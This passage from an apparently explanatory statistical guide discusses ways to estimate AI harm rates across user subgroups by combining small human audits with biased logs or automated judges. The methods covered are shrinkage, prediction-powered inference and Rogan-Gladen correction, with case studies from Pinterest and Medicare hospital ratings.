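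Double shrinkage had the lowest error in all seven divisions with a trial of 8,000 women, and in five of the seven with a trial of 1,000. It's hard to tell how much of its advantage came from the observational data, because the simulations didn't include a method that shrank the trial estimates toward zero and ignored the observational study. A trial of 1,000 women in 30 subgroups has about 33 women in each, too few to measure an effect on heart disease, so shrinking the noisy estimates toward zero would reduce their error even without the observational data. In a harm audit, the comparable gain would come from shrinking subgroup estimates toward the pooled rate. That gain would be smaller if subgroups' harm rates differ more from the pooled rate than these treatment effects differ from zero.

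### Testing the log first

In another approach, test-then-pool, the evaluator first tests whether the gap between the audit and log estimates could be due to chance. If it could, the evaluator combines the two estimates by inverse-variance weighting. Otherwise, the evaluator uses the audit alone.

*Data fusion for efficiency gain in ATE estimation* (Lin, Tarp and Evans, 2024) identifies the weakness of this rule. A small trial rarely has enough data to detect a bias, so the analyst usually ends up pooling. In the running example, a gap must exceed 4.7 points to be significant at the 5% level. Only F's gap does, so F keeps its audited rate of 12%, while the rule replaces the audited rates of A to E with logged rates half as large. If the evaluator instead tests all six gaps together, the test clearly rejects the log and every subgroup keeps its audited rate.

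Soft thresholding avoids the sudden jump between using and ignoring the log. For small gaps, it does the same as test-then-pool. For large gaps, it moves the audited rate toward the logged rate by a fixed amount, which is 1.96 standard errors of the gap if the test is at the 5% level. A third rule applies the formula for the best weight to each subgroup separately, using the observed gap as the estimate of b. D and F have the same logged rate, so comparing them shows how the rules differ.

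| Rule | Estimate for D | Estimate for F |
|---|---|---|
| Audit alone | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Inverse-variance weighting | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Test, then pool | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| Soft thresholding | 3.0% | 7.3% |
| Separate weight from each gap | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| Green-Strawderman, raw log | 5.4% | 10.2% |

The rule with separate weights barely changes F's audit estimate, which is attractive if F's users really do report fewer of their harms. It isn't guaranteed to be more accurate than the audit alone, but Lin, Tarp and Evans cite a proof that its mean squared error is never more than 2.25 times that of the trial when the two sources are independent.

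They also compared many such methods on simulated data, with a trial of 300 people and an observational study of 1,200. Most methods had a lower error than the trial alone when the bias was less than about two of the trial's standard errors, and a higher error when it was larger. When the bias was very large, most methods gave the observational data little or no weight and did about as well as the trial alone. Moderate biases are therefore the dangerous ones, because they are large enough to increase the error but too small to detect reliably. The methods that gained the most from good observational data also lost the most from bad data. These results are for a single overall effect, where no James-Stein guarantee applies.

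Researchers disagree about soft thresholding. Lin, Bickel and Ding recommend it because its worst-case error is lower than that of test-then-pool, which does badly at moderate biases. Lin, Tarp and Evans advise against a closely related method because a bad source still moves the estimate by the same fixed amount, however large the gap becomes. The second argument seems more important for an evaluator who worries that the log fails completely in one subgroup. In the running example, soft thresholding would move the estimate for F to 7.3% even if the log recorded no harms there.

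An evaluator with outside knowledge can instead set a limit on the bias and ask whether the decision depends on it. Lin, Bickel and Ding define the b-value as the smallest bias, in standard errors of the unbiased estimate, at which the combined data no longer support a conclusion. In a simplified version for D, the log's estimate is 3.0%, so the true rate can exceed the 10% threshold only if the log is too low by about 7 points. If a follow-up survey showed that users report at least half of their harms, the evaluator could rule that out. The same calculation applies to F only if the survey also covered F's users.

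### Logs that don't match the subgroups

The log may not record every attribute that defines a subgroup; it might include users' languages but not their ages. *Data Integration for Estimating Subgroup-Specific Conditional Average Treatment Effects* (2026) handles outside information that is coarser than the subgroups. It calculates one set of estimates from the trial alone and a second set that must agree with the outside information, then uses a James-Stein formula to shrink the first set toward the second.

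An evaluator could also use regression to estimate the effects of language and age on harm, instead of a separate rate for every combination. *Data enriched linear regression* (Chen, Owen and Shi, 2015) introduced a method that fits one regression to the small dataset and another to the large one, with a penalty on the difference between their predictions. With normal errors, at least five coefficients and enough data to estimate the noise, some estimator of this kind beats using the small dataset alone, no matter how biased the large one is. Compared with using the small dataset alone, Chen and colleagues found much lower error when the bias was small and practically the same error when it was large.

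Harm is a yes-or-no outcome, so a logistic regression would suit it better. *Integrating External Summary Information via James-Stein Shrinkage* (Han, Li and Taylor) extends the guarantee to such models for large samples. It tests the method on a model that predicts aggressive prostate cancer, using data from about 400 patients and the published coefficients from an earlier study of 5,519 men. Forcing the new model to agree with the earlier study raised its average squared error from 0.131 to between 0.144 and 0.148. The James-Stein versions avoided this loss by giving the new data 93% to 98% of the weight. Their error was only very slightly lower than that of a model fitted to the new data alone, because the earlier study added almost no useful information.

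### Learning how the biases vary

Most of these methods summarise the biases in a single number, their typical size. With enough subgroups, an evaluator can estimate the whole distribution of the biases. *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing* (Ling, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the unbiased estimate and uses this distribution to decide how far to move it back toward the biased one. The method assumes nothing about how the true rates vary. Its simplest version assumes that the biases follow a normal distribution whose mean can differ from zero, so it automatically removes an offset common to all subgroups.

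One test of rebiasing used LM Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. For each of 298 pairs of models, the test estimated how often people preferred one model to the other, using human votes on a fifth of the comparisons and an automated judge's scores on all of them. Intervals from the judge's scores alone missed the reference value 65% of the time, when they should have missed it 10% of the time. Intervals from the normal version of rebiasing missed it 11% of the time and were about 25% shorter than those from the human votes alone.

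A normal distribution fits the biases poorly if the log works well for most subgroups and fails in a few. Ling and colleagues simulated a case like this, in which half of the biases were zero and the other half had the same larger value. As that value grew, the normal version lost nearly all of its advantage over full correction. A version that estimated the shape of the distribution from the data kept much more of that advantage. With a log covering hundreds of subgroups, such a method could detect that a minority have very large biases, treat F as probably one of them, and leave its audited rate almost unchanged.

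Six subgroups are far too few for this. Even the normal version, which needs only a mean and a variance, goes wrong in the running example because maximum likelihood underestimates how much the biases vary. It doesn't account for their mean having been estimated from the same six gaps. As a result, the corrected log gets 85% of the weight, and F's estimated harm rate is 7.3%. The K − 3 formula gives 9.7% with the same audit, log and correction.

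## What changes when the audited cases are drawn from the log itself?

So far the auditors have drawn their cases independently of the log, so the evaluator could compare only the rates from the two sources. If the auditors instead draw at random from the log, every audited case has both a label from the auditors and a label from the log. The log's label may be a user report, an automated flag, or the output of an automated judge, which is a model that labels cases cheaply but makes errors. The evaluator can then check which harms the log missed in each subgroup.

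Suppose the 100 audited cases in each subgroup of the running example came from that subgroup's 50,000 log records, and the auditors checked whether the log had recorded each harm they found. The log had recorded 12 of the 24 harms in subgroups A to E and 3 of the 12 in F. It had flagged none of the harmless cases.

Drawing the audited cases from the log helps the evaluator judge why F's audited rate is high. The audit may have drawn an unlucky sample, or the log may miss more of F's harms. Three of F's 100 audited cases have a recorded harm, which matches the 3% in F's log as a whole, so the sample looks typical in this respect. If the log had recorded 6 of the 12 harms the audit found in F, the sample would have contained twice the usual share of recorded harms, and the evaluator would have had good reason to lower F's estimate. The log also seems to miss more harms in F than elsewhere,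 but the evidence for this is weak. If the log missed harms equally often in every subgroup, it would still record 3 or fewer of F's 12 about one time in seven.

### Prediction-powered inference

The standard way to use paired labels is prediction-powered inference:

estimate = judge's rate over the log + (human rate in the audit − judge's rate in the audit)

The first term is precise but biased, and the term in brackets estimates the bias from cases that have both labels. "Judge" here can mean any source of cheap labels, including the log's existing records. The estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the judge is, as long as the audited cases are a random sample of the log and nobody used their human labels to build the judge. The method's name is recent, but survey statisticians have used the formula since at least the 1970s as the "difference estimator", as Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata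 (2026) point out in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*.

With N unaudited log cases and n audited ones, the variance is

(variance of the judge's labels)/N + (variance of human label − judge's label)/n

The first part is close to zero when the log is large. The second depends on how consistently the two labels agree on individual cases. If the judge is always wrong by the same amount, the correction removes the error completely.

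The formula can backfire when the judge is poor, because subtracting an unrelated label only adds noise. The tuned version therefore gives the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate over the log − judge's rate in the audit)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original formula. For a log much larger than the audit, the best value is the covariance of the two labels divided by the variance of the judge's labels. The variance is then (1 − ρ²) times that of the human labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between the two labels across cases. So n human labels are worth

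n / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge. At a correlation of 0.7, ρ² is 0.49, and 100 labels are worth 100/0.51, or about 196.

A judge can miss many harms and still reach a correlation of 0.7 with the human labels. In subgroup D, where the audited harm rate is 6%, the log recorded half of the harms with no false positives, and its correlation with the human labels is about 0.7. With separate samples, an evaluator who knew the size of the log's bias could have raised D's 100 audited cases to the equivalent of at most 163. Pairing each human label with the log's label for the same case raises them to about 194, and the evaluator doesn't need to know the bias. For F, where the log caught only a quarter of the harms, the correlation is 0.48 and 100 paired labels are worth about 129.

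For yes-or-no labels, the tuned estimate averages the audit's harm rates for flagged and unflagged cases, weighted by each group's share of the log. In F, the log flags 3% of cases, and every flagged case in the audit was harmful. Of the 97 audited cases without a flag, 9 were harmful, or 9.3%. The estimate is therefore 3% + 97% × 9.3%, which is 12%. If the log had flagged 6 of the 12 harmful cases in the audit, but still 3% of cases overall, 6 of the 94 unflagged cases would have been harmful and the estimate would have been 9.2%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, this is the most precise estimate of its kind from yes-or-no labels without further assumptions.

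### How good does the judge have to be?

The table gives the value of 100 human labels for judges of different quality. The last column assumes that the judge's labels vary as much as the human ones.

| Correlation with human labels | Tuned weight | Full weight (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 | 71 |
| 0.5 | 133 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 196 | 167 |
| 0.9 | 526 | 500 |

Giving the judge full weight is worse than using no judge when the correlation is below 0.5. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of automated judges that rate how AI applies to different occupations, giving weakly correlated judges full weight made the standard deviation of the estimates up to 1.8 times that of the human labels alone. A tuned weight removed this increase but improved very little on the human labels, with standard deviations between 0.96 and 1.02 times theirs.

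Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, derives rules of thumb from simulations. A judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and the human labels is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if that figure is below 0.2. At 0.4, 100 human labels combined with the judge's scores are worth 167 human labels alone. Arawjo's software does not apply the correction with fewer than 15 human labels. Arawjo also found that, for many of the usual measures of agreement on numeric scores, uncorrected judge scores were most likely to produce a false finding when agreement was "almost perfect", so high agreement is no reason to skip the correction.

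The same judge is less useful when harms are rarer. The judge in the earlier example catches 80% of harms and wrongly flags one harmless case in a thousand. At a true harm rate of 6%, its correlation with the truth is 0.88, and 100 labels combined with its flags give about as much precision as 440 labels alone. At a true rate of 0.07%, most of its flags are false alarms, the correlation falls to 0.54, and the same 100 labels are equivalent to about 140.

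At a harm rate of 0.07%, 100 human labels would almost certainly include no harmful cases. The labels would then all be the same, so their covariance with the judge's labels would be zero, and the tuned estimate would be 0% with an estimated error of zero. A clean sample of 20 cases gives the same false certainty, and using an automated judge doesn't remove it.

### Correcting each subgroup, then shrinking

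Prediction-powered inference treats each subgroup separately, and keeping every estimate unbiased limits what it can gain. Its error can't fall below the part of the human labels that no judge could predict case by case. Yet a judge can be wrong about many individual cases and still get a subgroup's average almost exactly right, if its mistakes cancel out. Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, use the judge in both ways: to correct each subgroup's rate and as a target for shrinkage. The method has four steps:

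1. In each subgroup, find the best λ and calculate the tuned estimate and its variance, v.
2. Take the judge's average over the subgroup's unaudited cases as the target.
3. Choose one number, ω, for all subgroups together.
4. Give the tuned estimate a weight of ω/(ω + v) and the judge's average the rest.

ω plays the part of the judge's typical squared bias, and the weights have the same form as in empirical Bayes, so subgroups with noisier estimates move further toward the judge.

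To choose ω, Li and Ignatiadis extend Stein's unbiased risk estimate. If a subgroup's estimate moves a fraction b of the way to the judge's average, its estimated squared error is

(1 − 2b)v + 2bc + b² × (tuned estimate − judge's average)²

The only new term is 2bc, where c is the covariance between the tuned estimate and its target. The two are related because both depend on the judge's labels on the unaudited cases. When the log is much larger than the audit, c is close to zero. As before, the evaluator picks the value with the lowest total over all subgroups.

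Li and Ignatiadis prove that, as the number of subgroups grows, the result is at least as accurate on average as both the tuned estimates and the judge's averages. The proof doesn't require normally distributed errors, but it treats the variances and correlations as known. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate them from the audited cases.

The next table applies the method to the running example, with the log's records as the judge. The calculation uses one variance for all six subgroups, based on the pooled audit, so that a subgroup's observed harm doesn't affect how far its estimate moves.

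| Subgroup | Harms in audit | Recorded in log | Log's overall rate | Tuned estimate | After shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| B | 4 | 2 | 2.0% | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| C | 5 | 2 | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4.9% |
| D | 6 | 3 | 3.0% | 6.0% | 5.5% |
| E | 7 | 4 | 3.5% | 6.5% | 6.0% |
| F | 12 | 3 | 3.0% | 12.0% | 10.4% |

The correction changes only C and E, where the audit happened to include slightly too few or too many recorded harms. Shrinkage then moves every estimate 18% of the way toward the log's raw rate, which brings back some of the bias the first step removed. The average of the six estimates falls from 6.0% to 5.4%. F's estimate falls the most, because a single ω can't account for the log being worse for F than for the others.

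### Amazon reviews and galaxies

Li and Ignatiadis tested the method on star ratings of 200 food products on Amazon, each with roughly 200 to 900 reviews. They treated the average of all a product's ratings as the truth. Then they hid 80% of the ratings at random and estimated the average from the rest, repeating this 200 times. The first judge was BERT, a small language model that predicted a review's star rating from its text. The second was the same model after further training on reviews of other products.

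They also estimated the share of spiral galaxies in each of 122 groups of galaxies, using an image classifier as the judge and volunteers' classifications as the labels. This share is closer to a harm rate, because each galaxy either counts as a spiral or doesn't. The table gives the mean squared error in thousandths.

| Method | Reviews, first judge | Reviews, better judge | Galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
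| Labels alone | 24.3 | 24.3 | 2.1 |
| Judge alone | 41.3 | 3.9 | 7.2 |
| Labels shrunk toward judge, no correction | 16.0 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Prediction-powered, full weight | 11.1 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 10.6 | 6.3 | 1.0 |
| Tuned, then shrunk toward overall average | 9.3 | 6.3 | 1.0 |
| Tuned, then shrunk toward judge | 8.5 | 3.3 | 0.9 |

With the first judge, the full method cut the error by about 65% compared with the labels alone, bringing the typical error from about 0.16 stars down to 0.09. Most of the gain came from the correction, even though the judge's own averages were much worse than those from the labels. With the better judge, the shrinkage mattered more. That judge's averages alone were more accurate than the tuned estimates, because the tuned estimates had to remain unbiased, and combining the two was better still.

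With the first judge, about 71% of the individual product estimates were closer to the truth than the average of the labels. Some of the other 29% were worse by chance, since a more precise estimate is sometimes further from the truth than a noisy one. Others were probably worse because shrinkage moved a good estimate toward a bad target, but the percentage doesn't separate the two causes. Tuning without shrinkage had already improved 70% of the estimates. Adding shrinkage reduced the total error by a further fifth but barely changed how many products benefited. In the galaxy data, shrinking toward the judge also lowered the total error, but the share of improved estimates stayed at about two thirds.

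### Judges that err differently by subgroup

Both steps use each subgroup's own labels to measure the judge's bias there. With only 20 or 40 labels per subgroup, that measurement is noisy. If the judge had the same error rates in every subgroup, the evaluator could reduce the noise by pooling the labels to estimate those rates once, then applying them to every subgroup.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction that evaluators can pool in this way. Known as the Rogan-Gladen estimator, it comes from medical screening:

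estimate = (judge's rate − share of harmless cases flagged) / (share of harms caught − share of harmless cases flagged)

In the running example, the log caught 15 of the 36 harms in the whole audit, or 42%, and flagged no harmless cases. Dividing F's logged rate of 3% by this pooled catch rate gives an estimated harm rate of 7.2%. Dividing by F's own catch rate of 25% gives 12%, so the pooled correction hides the difference that the evaluator is looking for.

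Using F's own figure isn't ideal either, because the Rogan-Gladen estimator then divides by a number based on only 12 harms. Its standard error for F is about 6 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for tuned prediction-powered inference on the same data. Chen and colleagues prove that even untuned prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that correcting with pooled error rates can make an estimate worse. Fiedler compared the accuracy of two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions, with a third model as the judge. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers, with a denominator in the formula above of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the uncorrected estimate put it 13 points behind. When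 both models shared one set of error rates, the corrected estimate put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind.

Tuned prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly showed Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 15 points, and the interval also missed the true value. Fiedler concludes that an evaluator should not rely heavily on any correction when the judge is that poor. The study compared models, not user groups, but the arithmetic would be the same for a judge that understands English conversations better than Spanish ones. Fiedler recommends checking the denominator separately for each model, and an evaluator could do the same for each subgroup.

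The alternative is to correct the judge. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats this as a problem of multicalibration, which requires a judge's errors to average out within every listed group at every score. Of the conversations a judge scores at 0.3, for example, about 30% should be harmful within each listed group, such as Spanish speakers or people over 60. A judge that met this standard would have the right average score in each listed group, but showing that it met the standard would still require human labels from each group.

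### Learning from the other subgroups

Emmenegger and colleagues ask how much an evaluator can learn about a judge from other subgroups while keeping the estimate for each subgroup valid. Their "tasks" can be subgroups, prompts or models.

Averaging the bias corrections across tasks fails if the judge's errors differ even mildly between tasks. In the running example, the average correction is 3.5 points, which would put F at 6.5%. If the evaluator applies the average correction first and then corrects the result with F's own labels, the average correction cancels out. It adds 3.5 points to the judge's rate both over the log and in the audit, and the formula subtracts one rate from the other.

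Rescaling the judge's scores doesn't help either. The variance of the tuned estimate depends on the judge only through its correlation with the human labels, and multiplying the scores by a constant or adding one leaves that correlation unchanged. So in large samples, an adjustment learned from other tasks can improve on tuning within the task only if it is nonlinear.

Suppose a judge scores conversations from 0 to 1, and human reviewers find almost no harm below 0.8 but a lot above it. Rescaling the scores with a curve that is flat below 0.8 would make them correlate more strongly with harm. One subgroup may have too few labels to fit that curve, but all the others combined may have enough.

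The remedy is to leave out one task at a time. To estimate F's harm rate, the evaluator fits a curve from judge scores to human labels using only the audited cases from A to E. Emmenegger and colleagues use isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never decreases. The evaluator then replaces every judge score in F with the curve's value and applies prediction-powered inference with F's own 100 labels. Those labels weren't used to fit the curve, so they can still correct it fairly. If judge scores relate to human labels differently in F, the curve will fit badly and F's interval will be wider, but at full weight the estimate remains unbiased.

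A second version also fits a curve to the task's own labels and mixes the two curves in the proportion that best predicts those labels. This protects against errors when tasks differ a lot, but it needs more labels to work well.

None of this can help in the running example, because the log has only two values, recorded and not recorded. A straight line already fits any two such points, so a more flexible curve adds nothing to tuning in large samples. An evaluator who wants to learn from other subgroups should therefore store the judge's graded score, not just its yes-or-no label.

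### Election answers from 72 comparisons

Emmenegger and colleagues used the method to test whether chatbots answer the same election question differently when users mention their race or party. They used answers that three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro) gave to 186 questions the day before the 2024 US presidential election. Each of the 72 tasks compared one model's answers to two kinds of user, for example one who wrote "I am a Democrat" and one who gave no affiliation.

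For each task, people rated how similar 40 pairs of answers were in meaning. Five people rated each pair, for a total of 14,400 ratings from 5,760 participants. GPT-5 mini was the automated judge. Leave-one-out recalibration gave clearly narrower confidence intervals than ordinary prediction-powered inference. As the number of labels grew, the mixed version's intervals became about as narrow as those from leave-one-out recalibration.

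Nobody knows the true human ratings for all 186 pairs, so the researchers could not check directly whether the narrower intervals still contained the truth. They ran a second test in which GPT-5 mini's ratings counted as the truth and a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, was the judge. The leave-one-out version again had the narrowest intervals, and it also had the lowest errors. But with few labels per task, the intervals of every tuned method missed the truth too often. Tuning picks the λ that makes the audited cases look most consistent, which makes the remaining error look too small. Setting λ to 1 improved coverage and hardly affected accuracy, because the recalibrated judge was already good. The researchers therefore left tuning out of the human study.

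This conflicts with the advice to always tune. Full weight is safe if the judge predicts the human labels well, but harmful if it doesn't. As a compromise for small samples, Arawjo proposes shrinking the estimated λ toward a steadier value, by an amount that depends on how uncertain the estimate is.

### Pinterest's daily measurements

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this general kind that Pinterest has used every day for over a year. The system estimates prevalence, defined as the share of all views that went to content breaking a given policy. The researchers chose this measure because user reports are incomplete, in part because people don't report content they went looking for. Across policies, prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed reports.

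Each day the system samples 10,000 to 100,000 items for a policy from the record of what users saw. A purely random sample would contain very few violations, so an item's chance of selection is proportional to its number of views times a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. The estimate divides each item's contribution by its chance of selection, which removes the bias from uneven sampling. A bad risk score makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, as long as every item has some chance of selection. In production, using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 compared with sampling by views alone.

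Evaluators could use the same idea to choose which log cases the auditors judge, which would partly solve the problem of audits that find no harm. But putting too much weight on the risk score can make estimates less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, weighting by the score narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, but weighting by its fourth power made the interval 2.9 times wider than weighting by the score did. A handful of sampled items with very low chances of selection then dominated every estimate.

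A language model labels the whole sample. Human reviewers label a random part of it, drawn with the same selection probabilities, to measure how many violations the model catches and how many harmless items it flags. When violations are rare, false alarms are the bigger problem. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure, but applies the Rogan-Gladen correction when the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the model's bias becomes large enough to be mistaken for a real change.

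One daily sample also provides figures by country, part of the site and age of content, but the correction that Dobi and colleagues describe uses a single pair of error rates for the whole sample. Suppose two countries both have a true rate of 0.1% and the model catches 90% of violations in each, but it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless views in one and 0.3% in the other. Their measured rates would be 0.19% and 0.39%, and a shared correction would not remove the difference. Separate error rates would require enough human labels from each country. For rare violations, most of those labels would have to be of harmless items, because the evaluator most needs to know the false alarm rate.

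### Cases that never entered the log

All of these methods correct labelling errors, but they can't correct for cases missing from the log. Suppose a fifth of F's conversations take place in a private mode that the company doesn't record, and 30% of those are harmful. If 12% of the recorded conversations are harmful, F's overall harm rate is 15.6%. Auditors who sample from the log will never see a private conversation, so more labels or a better judge would only narrow the interval around 12%. To find the harms in private conversations, the evaluator has to draw some audited cases from outside the log, and those cases won't come with a judge's label.

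## When is a common target wrong for model harms?

A common target makes sense when the subgroups are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their names would not change the evaluator's beliefs about their harm rates. The true rates may still differ a great deal.

Evaluators usually know how many cases each subgroup supplied, and often whether its users can report a harm in their own language. If such a fact predicts harm, a common target will be too low for one class of subgroups and too high for another. The evaluator can build the fact into the target, as additive targets do with age or language. Then only the remaining differences between subgroups need to be exchangeable.

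### Medicare's small hospitals

A well-documented failure comes from Medicare, the US public insurer for older people. In 2007 it launched a model for its website Hospital Compare, which tells patients how likely people are to die within 30 days of being admitted to each hospital with a heart attack. Many hospitals treat only a few heart attacks a year, so their raw death rates are very noisy. Medicare's model adjusts for patients' age and illnesses, then shrinks. Silber (2019), in *When Public Reporting Misleads the Public*, describes the result as roughly

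predicted rate = λ × (hospital's own rate) + (1 − λ) × (rate expected for its patients at a typical hospital)

For the smallest fifth of hospitals, λ was about 0.05, so 95% of the prediction came from the national pattern. Even very large hospitals generally had a λ below 0.5.

This would be reasonable if small hospitals were typical, but health researchers had repeatedly found that they weren't. For example, *Hospital volume and 30 day mortality for three common medical conditions* (Ross, Normand and Wang, 2010) found that hospitals with more patients had lower death rates for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia.

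Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) checked the model against Medicare claims for 208,157 heart-attack patients at 3,629 hospitals. A single small hospital has too few deaths to test a prediction, so they tested small hospitals as a group. They compared the group's average adjusted death rate from an ordinary regression, which doesn't shrink estimates, with the average from Medicare's model. The model's average was significantly too low. Silber later said that the risk of death was 50% higher at the smallest fifth of hospitals than at the largest fifth, and that the website nonetheless presented thousands of small hospitals as average. Adding each hospital's number of heart-attack patients (its volume) to the model significantly improved the predictions.

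Two of the same researchers and three others ran a stricter test in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* (George, Ročková and colleagues, 2017). Using 377,615 cases from 4,289 hospitals, they fitted the models to two years of data and checked the predictions on the following six months. In those six months, the 747 lowest-volume hospitals (at most 23 cases in three years) treated 1,302 patients. The researchers matched each of these patients to five similar patients at the 753 highest-volume hospitals, because the small hospitals' patients were older (84 on average, compared with 78) and sicker.

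| Deaths within 30 days | Smallest hospitals | Similar patients at largest hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 28.3% | 19.8% |
| Predicted with a common target | 23.1% | 21.6% |
| Predicted with a target that depends on volume | 28.4% | 20.7% |

The common target reduced a gap of 8.5 percentage points to 1.5. The repair gives each hospital its own target, on the log-odds scale that the model uses:

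target = a + b × log(volume + 1)

The model estimates b from the data. If volume didn't matter, b would be close to zero and every hospital would have the same target again. The estimate was −0.106, with a 95% interval from −0.116 to −0.096, which is clear evidence for higher targets for small hospitals.

The choice of target greatly changed what patients would learn. With a common target, only 30 of 4,396 hospitals had a 95% interval entirely above the national death rate, none of them in the smallest quarter. George and colleagues' most detailed model, which also uses nurse staffing and other hospital features, put 1,028 hospitals above the national rate, including 906 of the 1,116 in the smallest quarter.

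### The heart-valve study

Glance, Thirukumaran and colleagues (2020), in *Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings*, tried both kinds of target on 115,084 patients who had a heart valve replaced at 1,166 hospitals. The table shows the ratio of actual deaths to the number expected from the patients' condition, where 1 is average.

| Cases at the hospital | Observed ratio for the whole class | Median ratio with a common target |
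|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 1.90 | 1.02 |
| 25–49 | 1.37 | 0.98 |
| 50–124 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

When the target depended on volume, the medians no longer differed significantly from the observed ratios. The researchers also converted both sets of estimates into ratings from one to five stars. Of the 93 hospitals that had fewer than 25 cases and received three stars with the common target, 56 fell to one or two stars with the volume-dependent target.

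For larger hospitals, the two sets of star ratings mostly agreed. Glance and colleagues conclude that Medicare's method doesn't distort star ratings above 25 cases, its cutoff for publishing results. That may be true of the stars, which are a coarse measure, but for hospitals with 25 to 49 cases, the median ratio was still more than a quarter below the observed one. That error matters to an evaluator who compares harm rates with a fixed threshold, such as 10%, even if the ranking hardly changes.

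### Is it fair to judge a small hospital by its class?

If the target depends on volume, an excellent small hospital gets an estimate close to the poor average of other small hospitals. *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012), which Medicare commissioned from a committee of statisticians, discusses this problem but neither endorses nor rejects including volume in the target.

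They had two statistical worries besides the unfairness to good small hospitals. Poor care can cause low volume as well as result from it, because patients may avoid a hospital with a bad record. Small hospitals may also look worse than they are if the model doesn't fully capture how sick their patients were. Both problems could arise with AI systems. A chatbot may have few users in some language because it served them badly and many left, or those who remain may ask it riskier questions.

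The committee suggested using volume from an earlier period, or features that don't depend on recent results, such as the number of beds. George and colleagues tried the number of beds and found that it was also strongly associated with death rates.

Silber replies that a common target doesn't protect good small hospitals either, since it makes every small hospital look average. A class target is at least less biased on average. Ash (2013), in *When profiling hospitals the shrinkage target matters*, argues that the target should also reflect proven safety measures, such as surgical checklists, to give good hospitals of any size a better chance of recognition.

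The fairness objection seems weaker for AI harms. A hospital can lose patients or income because of an unfair rating, but a harm rate for Spanish speakers over 60 measures the AI system's performance, not theirs. If the estimate is too high, the usual result is an unnecessary follow-up audit. The objection becomes stronger again if the company might respond by withdrawing the system from that group.

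### A subgroup with ten audited cases

The running example can reproduce Medicare's mistake. Add a seventh subgroup, G, with a true harm rate of 12% but only 10 audited cases. The chance that the auditors find no harm in G is 0.88¹⁰, or 28%. If they find none, the beta-binomial formula with γ = 93 and a target of 6% gives

(0 + 5.6) / (10 + 93) = 5.4%

G's own cases get less than 10% of the weight, so finding harms among them would barely change the estimate. The estimate exceeds the evaluator's 10% threshold only if at least five of the ten cases are harmful, which would happen in about one audit in 270.

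Shrinkage lowers the mean squared error of G's estimate from about 106 squared points to about 30. But nearly all of the remaining error is squared bias, so the estimate is too low in almost every audit, by 5.4 points on average. The lower mean squared error is therefore of little help to an evaluator trying to find rates above 10%.

Auditors can't detect this from G alone, but they can if there are many subgroups like it. Suppose there are 20, and the evaluator shrinks them all toward 6%. The estimates average 6.6%, which predicts about 13 harms in a fresh audit of ten cases from each subgroup, but the auditors would find about 24. George and colleagues used this check on hospitals, adding up the predictions for a class of hospitals and comparing the total with new outcomes.

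If the evaluator then uses 12% as the target for small subgroups and keeps γ at 93, a subgroup with no harm in ten cases gets an estimate of 10.8%. That is much closer to the truth for G. But a small subgroup with a true rate of 2% would also show no harm in ten cases 82% of the time, and would get the same estimate. The evaluator can't tell the two apart with ten cases, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the chosen target.

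### Testing for a link between size and harm

Chen (2022), in *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters*, recommends plotting the estimates against their standard errors and fitting a smooth curve as a diagnostic. The curve should be flat if precision is unrelated to the true values. Chen tried this on estimates of how well poor children from each US neighbourhood do as adults. Neighbourhoods with few poor children had noisier estimates but tended to have better outcomes, so a common target was too low for them.

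Harm rates are better plotted against the number of cases than against their estimated standard errors, because the standard error depends on the rate itself and would rise with it even if size had no effect on the rate. If the auditors chose the sample sizes, as in an audit with equal samples, it is better to use each subgroup's share of use instead of the number of cases.

Shrinkage can still be more accurate than the raw rates when subgroup size is linked to harm. In *Shrink Responsibly*, Hull and Kolesár (2026) prove that shrinking estimates toward their average lowers the average squared error if the units furthest from the average don't tend to have the largest standard errors. Their proof assumes that the analyst knows the average and spread of the true values, which is approximately true when there are many units. In data from a North Carolina school district, the condition appeared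 to hold for elementary schools but not for middle schools, where low-performing schools had noisier estimates.

When the condition fails badly, the evaluator may do better by not shrinking the estimates at all. Chen used each method to select the best neighbourhoods on 15 measures of children's outcomes. For a few measures, estimates shrunk to a common target picked worse neighbourhoods, on average, than the raw estimates did. An evaluator who uses such shrunk estimates to decide which subgroups to investigate could make the same mistake and overlook the small ones.

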